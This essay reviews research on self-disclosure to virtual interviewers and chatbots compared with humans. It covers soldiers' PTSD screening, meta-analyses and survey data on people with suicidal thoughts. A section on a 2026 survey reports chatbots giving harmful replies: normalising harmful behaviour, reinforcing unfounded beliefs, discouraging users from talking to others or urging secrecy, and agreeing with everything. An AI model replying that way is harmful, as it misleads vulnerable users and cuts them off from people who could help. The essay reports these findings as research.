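If virtual humans help because they reduce the fear of being judged, people prone to that fear should benefit most. Kang and Gratch (2010) report such a result in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*. They had 108 people imagine getting to know a possible flatmate, who asked ten increasingly personal questions, including ones about their deepest guilt and their most common sexual fantasy. A third saw the interviewer on ordinary video, a third saw video reduced to outlines, and a third saw a virtual human that nodded and shifted posture in response to them. Two coders rated how intimate the answers were.

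With the virtual human, people with more social anxiety disclosed more. They also spoke more words. Each additional standard deviation of social anxiety was associated with about half a standard deviation more disclosure (0.48), after controlling for how self-conscious people were in general. On video there was no significant link, with or without the filter.

A belief that the interviewer was automatic can't explain this, because the researchers told participants that another participant was controlling the virtual human. They also said that the two people would see each other in the same form, so participants who faced a virtual human thought that one hid their own face too. For a shy person, that may have mattered more than anything about the interviewer. The outlined video also obscured people's faces, though less completely.

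The statistics are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Each condition had only 36 people, and a link can be significant in one group but not in another without differing significantly between the two. Kang and Gratch do not report a direct test of that difference. They also acknowledge that role-play may engage people differently from a real conversation, and that the human interviewers were told to act like the virtual one, which may have made them odd to talk to.

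### Soldiers back from Afghanistan

The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the SimSensei experiment, and the military had an obvious use for its findings. American service members returning from deployment fill out the Post-Deployment Health Assessment. Three of its questions cover the core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoidance of reminders, and being constantly on guard or easily startled. The answers go into the person's military health record, and service members fear that they will lose postings or a security clearance if they screen positive.

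*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies with the virtual interviewer. In the first, 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan answered the three questions on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with the virtual human. Technical failures reduced the sample to 24. On average, they reported 0.25 symptoms out of three on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual human, or about 6, 8 and 19 positive answers in total.

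The virtual human differed significantly from both forms, but the forms did not differ significantly from each other. The lack of a difference between the forms is a little surprising, because an earlier study by Warner and colleagues had found two to four times as many symptoms among soldiers who answered anonymously. But Warner's team compared volunteers for an anonymous survey with the whole group of returning soldiers, and people with symptoms may have been more willing to volunteer. The first study also had only 24 people, so it could have missed a real benefit of anonymity.

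The virtual human's questions were much easier to say yes to than those on the official form. On the form, soldiers report whether, in the past month, a frightening or horrible experience has left them "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled". The virtual human asked for any recent times when the soldier had felt jumpy, and plenty of people with no disorder could think of one.

The second study, with 132 veterans and serving members, fixed this by putting the virtual human's wording on the anonymous form. The difference shrank, with the 126 people who completed both reporting an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual human and 1.05 on the form (*p* = 0.08). The difference became significant (*p* = 0.02) when the researchers adjusted for scores on a separate, longer PTSD questionnaire.

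The researchers then split people at the median of that questionnaire.

| Group | Anonymous form | Virtual human | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder symptoms (64 people) | 0.17 | 0.53 | +0.36 |
| More severe symptoms (62 people) | 1.95 | 1.92 | −0.03 |

The effect appeared only in the group with milder symptoms. Lucas and colleagues suggest that some of these people hide their symptoms on paper questionnaires, and that a virtual human could identify those whom ordinary screening misses.

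People still in service reported far fewer symptoms than veterans (0.16 against 1.27), and the virtual human did not increase their reporting any more than it did veterans'. One might have expected a larger increase, because they have careers to protect. But judging from the averages, only about 16 participants were still in service, so the study is mostly of veterans, for whom the official form no longer mattered.

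### Does rapport add to anonymity?

Lucas and colleagues argue that the extra symptoms people reported to the virtual human must be due to rapport, because the anonymous form offered the same anonymity. The interview was, if anything, slightly less anonymous because it put participants' faces on video, which helps their case. But a form and a conversation also differ in ways other than rapport.

Everybody completed the anonymous form before talking to the virtual human. A veteran who ticked "no" to the question about avoidance may have remembered an example ten minutes later, during the conversation. The researchers point out that some soldiers in the first study completed the official form last and that the effect was still largest there. They concede that this doesn't rule out an order effect for the anonymous form, which always came first.

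On the form, people decided for themselves whether their experience counted as a symptom, whereas in the interview they talked and two coders decided. One man described leaving gatherings early and avoiding certain people, which the coders counted as a symptom, though he might not have ticked the box for it himself. The two coders always agreed, so they shared a standard, but participants might have applied a different one. People with severe symptoms will be counted either way, so a lower threshold in the interview would raise the count mostly among people with mild symptoms, which is the pattern in the table. The researchers accept that open-ended questions may have contributed and propose testing them on paper.

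Rapport could contribute to this without making anyone more honest. Von der Pütten and colleagues found that nodding nearly doubled how much people said, and longer answers give coders more material in which to find a symptom.

Regression to the mean may also account for some of the pattern. Any questionnaire catches some people on an unusually good day or in a dismissive mood, and they tend to score closer to average the next time. If such a mood lowered people's scores on both the long questionnaire and the anonymous form, which they took in the same visit, the "milder" group would contain many people whose form scores were too low. They would rise in the interview, and the "severe" group would fall. Suppose that the virtual human raised everyone's count by *s*, and that regression moved the two groups by *r* in opposite directions. Then

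$$s + r = 0.36, \qquad s - r = -0.03,$$

which gives *s* ≈ 0.17 and *r* ≈ 0.20. On this reading, the benefit to the milder group is about half regression, and the rest is the overall difference that had a *p* value of 0.08. The calculation shows only that the data allow this. The researchers did not split people by the anonymous form itself, which would have made regression almost certain, and nobody knows how much the errors on the two questionnaires overlapped. People with almost no symptoms on the form also had little room to go anywhere but up.

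A better test would give half the participants the interview first, let everyone answer in their own words in both formats, and check the results against a full clinical assessment. Until somebody does this, the claim that rapport increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity is a reasonable hypothesis with modest support.

### Later comparisons

Later researchers have mostly compared different interviewers, rather than telling people different things about the same one. Pickard and Roster (2020) randomly assigned 158 students to answer sensitive open-ended questions from a human interviewer, a virtual human, or a computer that played a recorded voice and showed no face. The study measured disclosure using both the students' own reports and trained judges' scores. Students disclosed most to the voice without a face, and how much they disclosed to the virtual human and the human interviewer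 did not differ significantly.

This fits poorly with the rapport claim, since the interviewer with the fewest social cues did best. A University of Auckland trial had a similar result. Healthy adults gave the most socially desirable answers about loneliness to a digital human and the least to an online questionnaire, with a chatbot in between, according to MedPath's *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information*. The researchers adapted some of their open-ended questions from the 2014 journal paper, according to the trial's registration with ANZCTR, the Australian and New Zealand trials registry, so their work was close to the original experiment. Both results agree with the older finding that people revealed less to a talking face than to plain text.

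Later research supports mere belief that the interviewer is automated more than it supports rapport as an explanation for disclosure. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* compared human and automated interviewers, by voice and by text message, without showing a face. People reported more disapproved-of behaviour to the automated interviewers, and this did not depend significantly on whether they spoke or typed. Text hides a human interviewer's voice and expression, so knowing that a person is there may be enough to inhibit people. But the automated interviewers had this advantage only on certain questions, such as how often people drank or went to religious services. Belief can also have the opposite effect, at least with text chatbots. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people disclosed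 more to the chatbot introduced as human.

These findings are compatible if a nodding face encourages longer answers but also makes people want to look good. That desire would matter more for a question about loneliness or drinking than for one about their proudest moment.

### Whether the benefit lasts

Each of these experiments measured a single meeting. Gratch and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade. They cite a doctoral study as showing that social desirability bias grew over time among people who used a virtual human and declined among those who used text, though the study gives this only limited support.

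In *Social Desirability Bias and Engagement in Systems Designed for Long-Term Health Tracking* (Vardoulakis, 2013), 375 people could report on their drinking weekly for 16 weeks, either to an animated character called Tanya or through a text interface. More than half never completed a second session, so the analysis of change over time covers only the first six weeks and the 127 people who completed at least three sessions. Vardoulakis advises readers to treat this analysis as pilot data.

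Most of the bias was there from the start. In the first week, people who talked to Tanya set a lower limit for their own moderate drinking than people who used text (3.79 drinks against 4.15), and the gap persisted. They also reported about a third of a drinking day less per week, though chance could explain that difference. Only reports of sensible precautions, such as eating before drinking, diverged over time. They rose with Tanya and fell with text, a difference of about 0.1 points a week. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.22, so there may have been no real change.

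At the end, 58 people answered a follow-up questionnaire, and those who had used text rated their answers as more honest (5.85 out of 6, against 5.4 with Tanya). That fits the other evidence that people are somewhat less candid when the interviewer has a face. But no one in the study reported their drinking to a human interviewer, so it can't show whether a virtual human's advantage over a person shrinks with familiarity.

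## Chatbots compared with human conversation partners

The virtual interviewers worked through a list of questions, but people who confide in a chatbot usually want something back, such as sympathy or advice. Whether they think the listener can help may therefore matter as much as their fear of being judged. On average across several experiments, people disclosed about as much to chatbots as to human partners.

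Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an early comparison in 2018. They told participants at random that they would be chatting with a chatbot or with a person, and randomly assigned them to discuss feelings or facts. Every partner was actually a person. The partners chatted online with participants for 25 minutes without knowing what the participants believed, according to *self disclosure*, a web page about the experiment. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that there were 98 participants, and that those who thought they had confided in a chatbot gained as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits as those who thought they had confided in a person. The benefits depended on whether they disclosed feelings or only facts.

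Having people play the chatbot gave it conversational skills that no real chatbot had in 2018. It also isolated the effect of what participants believed about their partner, much as the experiment with the supposedly automatic interviewer did. But Ho and her colleagues assigned the type of conversation, so their experiment is mainly evidence of what people gain from disclosing, and less of how much they would choose to disclose. The sample was also too small to establish that the benefits were equal.

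### Less fear, but less trust

*Digital Confessions* (2024), a study by researchers at Tilburg University, compared self-disclosure to a chatbot and to a human partner, each of which showed either a little empathy or a lot. The 286 participants rated their disclosures as equally intimate with either partner. They were less afraid of being judged by the chatbot, but they trusted the human more.

These two differences may have cancelled out. People felt freer to speak to the chatbot but had less reason to, and they told it about as much as they told a person. But the experiment only weakly supports this explanation, because perceived anonymity was the only factor that directly affected how intimate people's disclosures were. Trust and fear of judgment may have influenced disclosure only through other factors, or not at all.

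The Tilburg researchers interpret the equal intimacy as support for the "computers are social actors" theory, the theory that people can respond socially to a machine much as they do to a person. But this doesn't easily explain why participants' fear and trust differed between the chatbot and a person.

The result also does not rule out a small difference. An experiment with 286 people in two equal groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.33, but it would usually miss an effect half that size.

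### What changes when people hear that the partner is human

PsyPost reported an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, but the experiment had only 22 participants. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had each participant talk to two identical chatbots in random order, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant called Sam. Both asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more to him, and found the conversation more comforting.

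However, most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction itself made people more sociable, whether or not they believed it. Alternatively, people may have been going along with the experimenter, since it is polite to answer in full sentences when a researcher introduces somebody as a colleague, even if one has doubts. People gave D12 shorter answers but expressed stronger emotions in them, both positive and negative, so it would be misleading to say simply that they "opened up more" to Sam.

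In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the label separately from that of the replies' quality. In their study, 492 students in Germany did a text version of an exercise that makes strangers feel close quickly, in which partners answer the same series of questions and read each other's answers. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance and added random delays to make the exchange seem live. Some answers came from real students, and the others came from PaLM 2, a Google language model now several generations old, which the researchers had asked to invent six students and answer as them.

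Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant more closeness. The table gives the averages for the "deep talk" questions, which covered subjects such as people's most treasured memories. Kleinert and colleagues report the figures in the first column, and those in the second are approximate, calculated from their other published averages.

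| Who wrote the replies | Participant told "human" | Participant told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| Language model | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

When everyone thought their partner was human, the model's replies produced more closeness than the students' did (*p* = 0.028), probably because the students it invented revealed more about themselves. In small talk, the real students' replies produced more closeness, but that difference could be due to chance.

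Averaging over who had written the replies, people felt somewhat less close to a partner they thought was an AI (3.72 against 4.17, *p* = 0.028). The data support this more clearly than the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The table seems to show that pattern, since the model's lead disappears in the second column, but the test of whether the label changed the size of the lead was not significant (*p* = 0.155). With about 84 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss such a change or make one appear by chance.

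Participants' own disclosure barely changed with the label. The researchers measured it by counting words about the self, emotions and other people, relative to the length of the answer. The average score was 34.1 whether people thought they were writing to an AI or to a human, with a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Answers to the supposed AI were about 8 per cent shorter (182 words against 198), so participants disclosed slightly less in total.

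This is a crude measure of disclosure, since "My friends make me happy" would score very highly and "it happened again last night" would score zero. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded students who had mental health problems, were in therapy or abused alcohol or drugs, so the sample left out many people with something to hide. That was reasonable in a study of how friendships begin, but it means the experiment can't show whether a student with a drinking problem would rather tell a machine than a person.

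### The average across nine studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of the overall difference. It covers 162 experiments in which people interacted with either a machine or a human partner that had the same role and performed equally well. The partners could differ in voice and appearance, but otherwise only in whether participants believed they were human or machine. The studies measured many kinds of behaviour and experience, and nine of them, with 21 effect sizes, measured self-disclosure.

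The average difference in self-disclosure was a Hedges' *g* of 0.025 in favour of the machine, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21. (Hedges' *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples.) If one person talking to a machine and one talking to a human were paired at random, the one talking to the machine would disclose more in about 51 pairs out of 100, with a confidence interval from about 45 to 56.

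This is a serious problem for the claim that people generally tell machines more, and equally for the opposite claim, which Laban has made about first meetings from his own experiments. A difference as large as the one older research found between computer forms and interviewers (0.62) lies far outside the interval.

To check whether they had too little data to show a difference, Zhou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.089, so the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as under the alternative hypothesis. By convention, this is strong evidence for no difference.

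How strong it is depends on the alternative. Zhou and colleagues used a standard one that gives even odds to a true difference larger than about 0.7 in one direction or the other. That is a very large effect for this field, and the data count heavily against it. Suppose that one instead expects a small effect, described by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The published estimate has a standard error of about 0.08. For a bell-curve alternative with standard deviation τ, an estimate *g* and a standard error *SE*, the Bayes factor is approximately

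$$BF_{10} \approx \sqrt{\frac{SE^2}{SE^2+\tau^2}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{g^2}{2\,SE^2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{SE^2+\tau^2}\right) \approx 0.39.$$

The data are then only about 2.6 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one, which the researchers' own scale would class as ambiguous. They repeated their analysis with a different alternative hypothesis, but it put even more weight on moderate and large effects. So the meta-analysis makes a large average difference very unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

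The result is also consistent with differences between topics. Suppose that in five studies people discussed hobbies and told the machine slightly less (−0.20), and that in the other four they discussed sexual health and told it slightly more (+0.25). The simple average would be zero. The nine studies did not vary significantly more than chance would predict (*p* = 0.11), which counts somewhat against such a split, but a test on nine studies can easily miss one. Because the variation was not significant, Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the topic or anything else changed the effect on disclosure. They also checked for publication bias only where they had ten or more studies, so they did not check for it in the self-disclosure results.

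The nine studies are also old for this technology. The search ended in February 2024, and no study of generative AI met the criteria. Matching the partners' performance makes their age less of a problem, because a clumsy chatbot could qualify only if its human counterpart was equally limited. But people's expectations of machines may have changed since the studies were done, and today's chatbots may be better listeners than the average stranger, a difference that a matched comparison deliberately excludes. Most of the experiments in the wider review also involved a single encounter in a laboratory or online, and all of them involved healthy adults.

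### When the problem is embarrassing

If the topic does matter, machines should do best when people have something to be ashamed of. Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago tested this in three experiments on professional advice. Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing*, summarises the experiments.

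In the first study, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. For some, the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, while for others it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human adviser, except when the cause was embarrassing. The comparison is well designed because only the shame attached to the problem changes.

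In the second study, with 744 people, the researchers varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers were. People chose the AI either when the problem was shameful enough, such as being caught exaggerating their qualifications, or when they heard that the AI was skilled enough. The advisers' differences in competence and in expected judgment together predicted people's choices better than either difference did alone.

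In the third experiment, the only one in which people disclosed anything real, they described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser. Two reviewers scored how directly they admitted its cause, how much detail they gave and whether they tried to justify themselves. People justified their behaviour to the human 33 per cent of the time and to the AI 15 per cent. Justifying oneself is a form of impression management, so this fits the idea that people care less about looking good to a machine. Whether they also told the AI more is unclear, because Vereckey gives no figures for directness or detail. The researchers also paid people more for disclosing more to either adviser, which might have kept any difference in detail small.

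A large Dutch experiment found no such effect of sensitive topics. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, asked 1,388 adults from a representative panel to imagine consulting a chatbot about a medical condition. Each person read about one condition that is easy to discuss, such as anaemia, and a more sensitive one, such as an eating disorder. Sensitivity made no significant difference to how willing they were to share personal information with the chatbot. They were slightly less inclined to use it for the sensitive condition (2.75 against 2.83 on a five-point scale), a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations.

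Beets and colleagues did not ask how willing people would be to tell a human, so the apparent contradiction with the other study may not be real. People should be more reluctant to discuss a sensitive topic with anybody, but the chatbot gains an advantage if their reluctance increases less with it than with a human. For example, someone might be equally willing to discuss anaemia and an eating disorder with a chatbot, but discuss only the anaemia with a colleague. The Dutch data are compatible with such an advantage and with none.

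The scenarios also removed much of the reason to prefer a machine. In the published examples, the imagined patient has already seen a doctor or psychologist about the condition, so the embarrassing conversation is over, and the chatbot is only answering a follow-up question or summarising a letter. When people say how likely they would be to share their medical data in these scenarios, they may be thinking more about leaks than about shame.

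Imagined scenarios may also underestimate the appeal of machines. Across the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, people rated machines much lower than humans on qualities such as empathy and rapport when they only imagined the interaction (−0.71), but about the same when it actually took place (0.08). The two figures come from different studies, but people may expect machines to be colder than they turn out to be. If so, the Dutch result is less discouraging for chatbots, and it is more impressive that embarrassment reversed people's preferences in the first advice experiment.

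### Does shame decide between fear and trust?

The Tilburg and advice experiments suggest the same explanation. People expect less judgment from a machine but also less understanding or help, and how much judgment matters depends on what they have to say. The machine's overall advantage, *A*, can then be written as

$$A = sF - T,$$

where *F* is how much less judgment a person expects from the machine, *s* is how much judgment would matter to them given the topic, and *T* is how much more they trust the human listener to understand and help. The machine comes out ahead when *s* is greater than *T*/*F*. None of these quantities has a natural unit, so the equation can't predict how many people will confide in a chatbot, but it does make predictions about direction.

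For neutral topics, *s* is close to zero and people should favour the human. This fits the longer answers people gave to "Sam" and the earlier Glasgow experiments, where people said more to a person than to a robot about subjects like work and hobbies. For shameful topics, the machine should do better, as it did in the advice experiments. Making the machine seem more competent should lower *T* and lead people to choose it more often, which also happened.

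In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate what it would be like to share it with an AI chatbot and with a human listener. People expected the human to be more judgmental (*d* = 0.71) but also to make them feel more supported (*d* = 0.43). Both expectations predicted which listener they chose, and support was a slightly better predictor than judgment. People didn't expect the AI to be worse at giving advice or keeping secrets, and if anything they expected it to be better at keeping secrets.

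People's beliefs about chatbots might correlate with choosing one because people who have decided on a chatbot then think of reasons to praise it. The researchers changed the order of the questions between studies to guard against this. They can't rule out that a general liking for AI raised every rating, but that wouldn't explain why people rated the AI better on judgment and worse on support.

The averages also combine two different groups. People who chose the human listener expected the human to be about as non-judgmental as the AI and at least as supportive, so they faced no trade-off. People who chose the AI expected more judgment from a human and only slightly more support. An experiment that assigns listeners at random mixes these groups, and their preferences can cancel out in the average.

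Shi and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they randomly assigned people to a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had asked for. People rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. The ratings measured support rather than disclosure, but they show how the average could be near zero even though people who choose to use chatbots are enthusiastic about them.

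Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. In the Tilburg experiment, fear and trust differed as the explanation requires, but neither directly affected how intimate people's disclosures were. In Pickard and Roster's experiment, students told a virtual human no more than they told a human interviewer. The virtual human's face may have discouraged them, but if so, the absence of judgment was not enough on its own to make them disclose more.

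The experiments that best support the trade-off measure whom people want to talk to. There is much less evidence that it affects what they say once a conversation has begun, perhaps because someone who has agreed to take part in a study and is already facing a question will often just answer it. Outside the laboratory, though, the choice of listener may decide whether people disclose anything at all.

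Topics can also be emotional without being shameful. The "deep talk" in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment included questions about treasured memories and what people value in a friendship, which few would be embarrassed to answer. If researchers group these with questions about debts or affairs as "intimate disclosure", the effect of shame will be hard to see.

### The harmless stranger

In nearly all these experiments, the human partner was a stranger whom the participant would never meet again. Strangers suit these experiments because they are easy to recruit, can follow a script and have no history with the participant, so they can be matched with a machine. But people deciding whether to confide in a chatbot are more likely to be comparing it with a parent, a friend or a therapist than with a stranger.

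All of these people can react in ways that matter to the person confiding in them. A mother may be upset for weeks. A friend may tell other friends, or behave differently the next time they meet. A therapist is harder to shock, but may decide the patient is in danger and act on it. A stranger can do hardly any of this, which is why people sometimes tell the person beside them on a train what they haven't told their family. Talking to a stranger by text is already quite like talking to a machine.

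When the human partner is a stranger, both *F* and *T* are small, because participants have little to fear from the stranger's opinion and little reason to expect deep understanding or lasting help. The difference between machine and human should therefore be small whatever the topic. If both *F* and *T* were four times as large for a mother as for a stranger, the advantage of telling the machine, or of telling the mother, would also be four times as large. The average of close to zero that Zhou and colleagues found is good evidence about strangers, but it cannot show that people would be equally open with a chatbot and with someone they know.

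In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), users of companion chatbots said that a bot was safer than people they knew because it had no connection to their social circle and so could not gossip or cause a falling-out. One user pointed out that being in the same circle also gives friends a reason to be discreet, since people who spread secrets lose friends.

One autistic participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) felt that people judged them for oversharing and said, "I feel more safe sharing certain things with AI." Another, recently divorced, spoke to over a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversations with someone who knew them. This person's obstacle was a lack of closeness, which experiments with paid strangers cannot reproduce.

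Laboratory experiments remove another barrier to disclosure, the worry about burdening the listener. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of software that encourages healthier habits, people could write diary entries for the system to use. They told it about matters such as the death of a relative, and one participant described these as things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". People don't have to worry about bothering a listener who is paid to be there. If chatbots help because they cannot be burdened, an experiment that compares them with paid listeners will miss that benefit.

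These accounts come from people who had used the systems and, in two of the studies, had sought out a companion chatbot. They will include few people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and talked to someone they knew instead. They also give people's own explanations of their behaviour, which may be wrong. They still show which comparisons people make, and these differ from the comparisons in the experiments.

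Using a stranger can also make machines look better than they are. A friend remembers what happened last year, notices when somebody looks ill and can bring food. None of this is possible in a 25-minute text chat, so the comparison leaves out most of the reasons to confide in a person. The bias could therefore favor either the machine or the human, and it probably differs between people with kind, discreet friends and people without them.

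A better experiment would recruit pairs of friends. One friend in each pair would answer questions on subjects ranging from dull to shameful, knowing whether the other friend, a stranger or a chatbot had been randomly assigned to read the answers and reply. Participants would need to be able to withdraw an answer before anyone saw it, and the number of withdrawals would be a measure of reluctance. If the trade-off is real, people should disclose the most to friends on subjects that aren't shameful, because they trust them, but disclosure to friends should also fall most steeply as the subjects become more shameful. The experiment would exclude people who have no friend to bring, and we would learn little from it about people who would otherwise have told nobody.

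## Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and no one else

People with suicidal thoughts face most of the barriers to disclosure. They may be ashamed of the thoughts, fear that a doctor will send them to hospital, and want to spare their families the worry. They therefore have unusually strong reasons to prefer confiding in a machine, but they also have a great deal to lose if it takes the place of a person who could have helped.

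According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* put this at over 1.35 million people a week, based on the 900 million users the company cites.

To get the percentage, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and used a detection system to flag them in real traffic. It described the result as an initial analysis that might change significantly as its methods improved. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate. Suppose that 15 users in 10,000 write about suicidal plans, and that the system catches 12 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand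 of the other users. It will flag about 22 people, nearly half of them in error, and the estimate will be 0.22 per cent instead of 0.15. OpenAI says it tolerates some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, but it doesn't give the rate of false alarms or of missed cases, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15 per cent is too high or too low.

The figure leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this counts messages, not people. Neither figure shows how many of these users had also told a friend or a doctor.

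### Why people in care still turn to a chatbot

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) studied people with serious mental health problems who use chatbots for support. They started with Reddit, collecting 3.3 million posts from 33 forums between January 2023 and January 2026. Software picked out 2,008 posts with sentences resembling both statements about using AI and statements of severe distress or suicide risk. The researchers read 230 posts and sorted what people described into 27 themes, such as fear of burdening others and shame at needing a machine.

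The researchers did not agree closely about which themes applied. When three of them independently marked the same 100 posts, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) was 0.56 for broad categories and 0.48 for individual themes. They therefore treat the themes as a way to organise people's accounts, and used them mainly to write survey questions.

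The survey covered 202 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All of them had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had a recent mental health problem. In that time, 51.5 per cent had had suicidal thoughts, and 37.1 per cent had actively thought of killing themselves. Most (71.3 per cent) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3 per cent had received no professional care in the past year. But only about half were in therapy, and someone who just collects a prescription may have few chances to talk.

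The table gives the main reasons people had for turning to AI. They could choose more than one.

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
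| Did not think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Perceived burden was the most common reason, ahead of fear of judgment, which most of the laboratory experiments studied. At least 22 per cent of participants cited burden without saying that they had no one to trust, even assuming that everyone who had no one also cited burden. These people seem to have had someone to tell but kept quiet to protect that person. One participant who feared the consequences of telling someone was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have been left alone if the participant had been admitted to hospital.

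When the researchers asked for the single most important reason, 49.0 per cent of people gave one involving other people, and 18.8 per cent gave cost or availability. Part of this gap comes from the questionnaire, which offered four reasons of the first kind and only two of the second. On average, each option of the first kind drew about 12 per cent of people, and each of the second about 9 per cent. The data support the claim that many people in care have trouble disclosing and that better access would not solve this. They don't show that access matters little, especially since only a small part of the sample had no care at all.

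### Similar benefits, more harm

Three-quarters of participants (74.8 per cent) found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0 per cent found them harmful or destabilising that often. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as other participants. But they reported more harmful replies (*d* = 0.57), more reliance on the chatbot (0.47) and more harmful or destabilising experiences (0.42). They were also more attached to it and more ashamed of using it.

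Varadarajan and colleagues counted three kinds of reply as harmful: encouraging or normalising harmful behaviour, reinforcing an unfounded belief, and discouraging the user from talking to other people. Among participants, 54.0 per cent had received at least one such reply. The share was 44.1 per cent among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7 per cent among those with such thoughts, and 90.5 per cent (19 of 21) among those who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

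These percentages may overstate the problem, because a single rare occurrence was enough to count. Reinforcing an unfounded belief was by far the most common type of reply (46.0 per cent). Discouraging people from talking to someone or suggesting secrecy was the least common, reported by 29 people (14.4 per cent), though it would most directly cut them off from others.

How often people used AI for support had almost no correlation with harmful replies, so heavier use doesn't explain why people at greater risk reported more of them. Chatbots may respond worse to people in crisis. These people may also raise subjects such as self-harm, which a chatbot is unlikely to normalise to someone who never mentions it. Distress may also affect how people remember or judge a conversation. The researchers saw no transcripts and surveyed everyone only once, so they can't separate these explanations or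 tell whether bad replies made people worse.

Of the 107 people who considered it very or extremely important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harming urges, 65 said that it did so often or almost every time. That is their own judgment, but a fair account of the risks has to include it. The other 42 did not reliably get this help.

### What people at risk want in reply

Participants rated how important seven qualities were in an AI that gives emotional support. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5. Warmth came last, but its average of 3.99 was still high, so participants still valued it. They seem to dislike flattery. Of those who had encountered a chatbot that agreed with everything they said, 68.5 per cent thought it should not behave that way.

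The researchers also asked people to rank six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking of killing themselves. Three replies gave crisis resources at once or brought in a human. The other three continued the conversation, for example by asking what kind of help the person wanted. The researchers scored preferences from −3 to +3 by subtracting the average rank of the first three replies from the average rank of the other three, so a positive score means a preference for resources or a human. The average score was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and +0.07 among people with two or more signs of risk.

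So escalation appealed least to the people for whom clinicians would most want it. However, even the group at greatest risk was about evenly balanced on average, and did not reject resources or human help. The score also combines things that users may feel differently about. Showing someone the number of a crisis line is not escalation, because no human learns anything unless the user calls. Only one of the six replies, connecting the person to a human immediately, would have passed the disclosure on, and 21.8 per cent of the whole sample ranked it first while 24.8 per cent ranked it last.

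There is also evidence that the prospect of intervention makes people less candid in surveys. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* is about research in which people repeatedly answer short questionnaires during daily life, with safety procedures for those who seem to be at risk. Of 81 participants who answered a question about whether they had altered their reports of suicidal thoughts, 48 said they had. If people withhold things from a questionnaire because of what somebody may do with the answers, replacing a human listener with a machine will not be enough to make them honest.

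All these results come from people who already used AI for support, so they exclude anyone who was put off by the idea. Of the participants, 77 per cent were white. The survey did not distinguish between chatbots. It had a question on whether AI was people's only source of mental health support, but none on whether they had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and told nobody else. About one in six (16.3 per cent) said AI was their only source of support. Of these people, 70 per cent had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48 per cent of the rest.

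### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about the conversations in the New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025) and later gave the nearly 1,800-page log to NPR.

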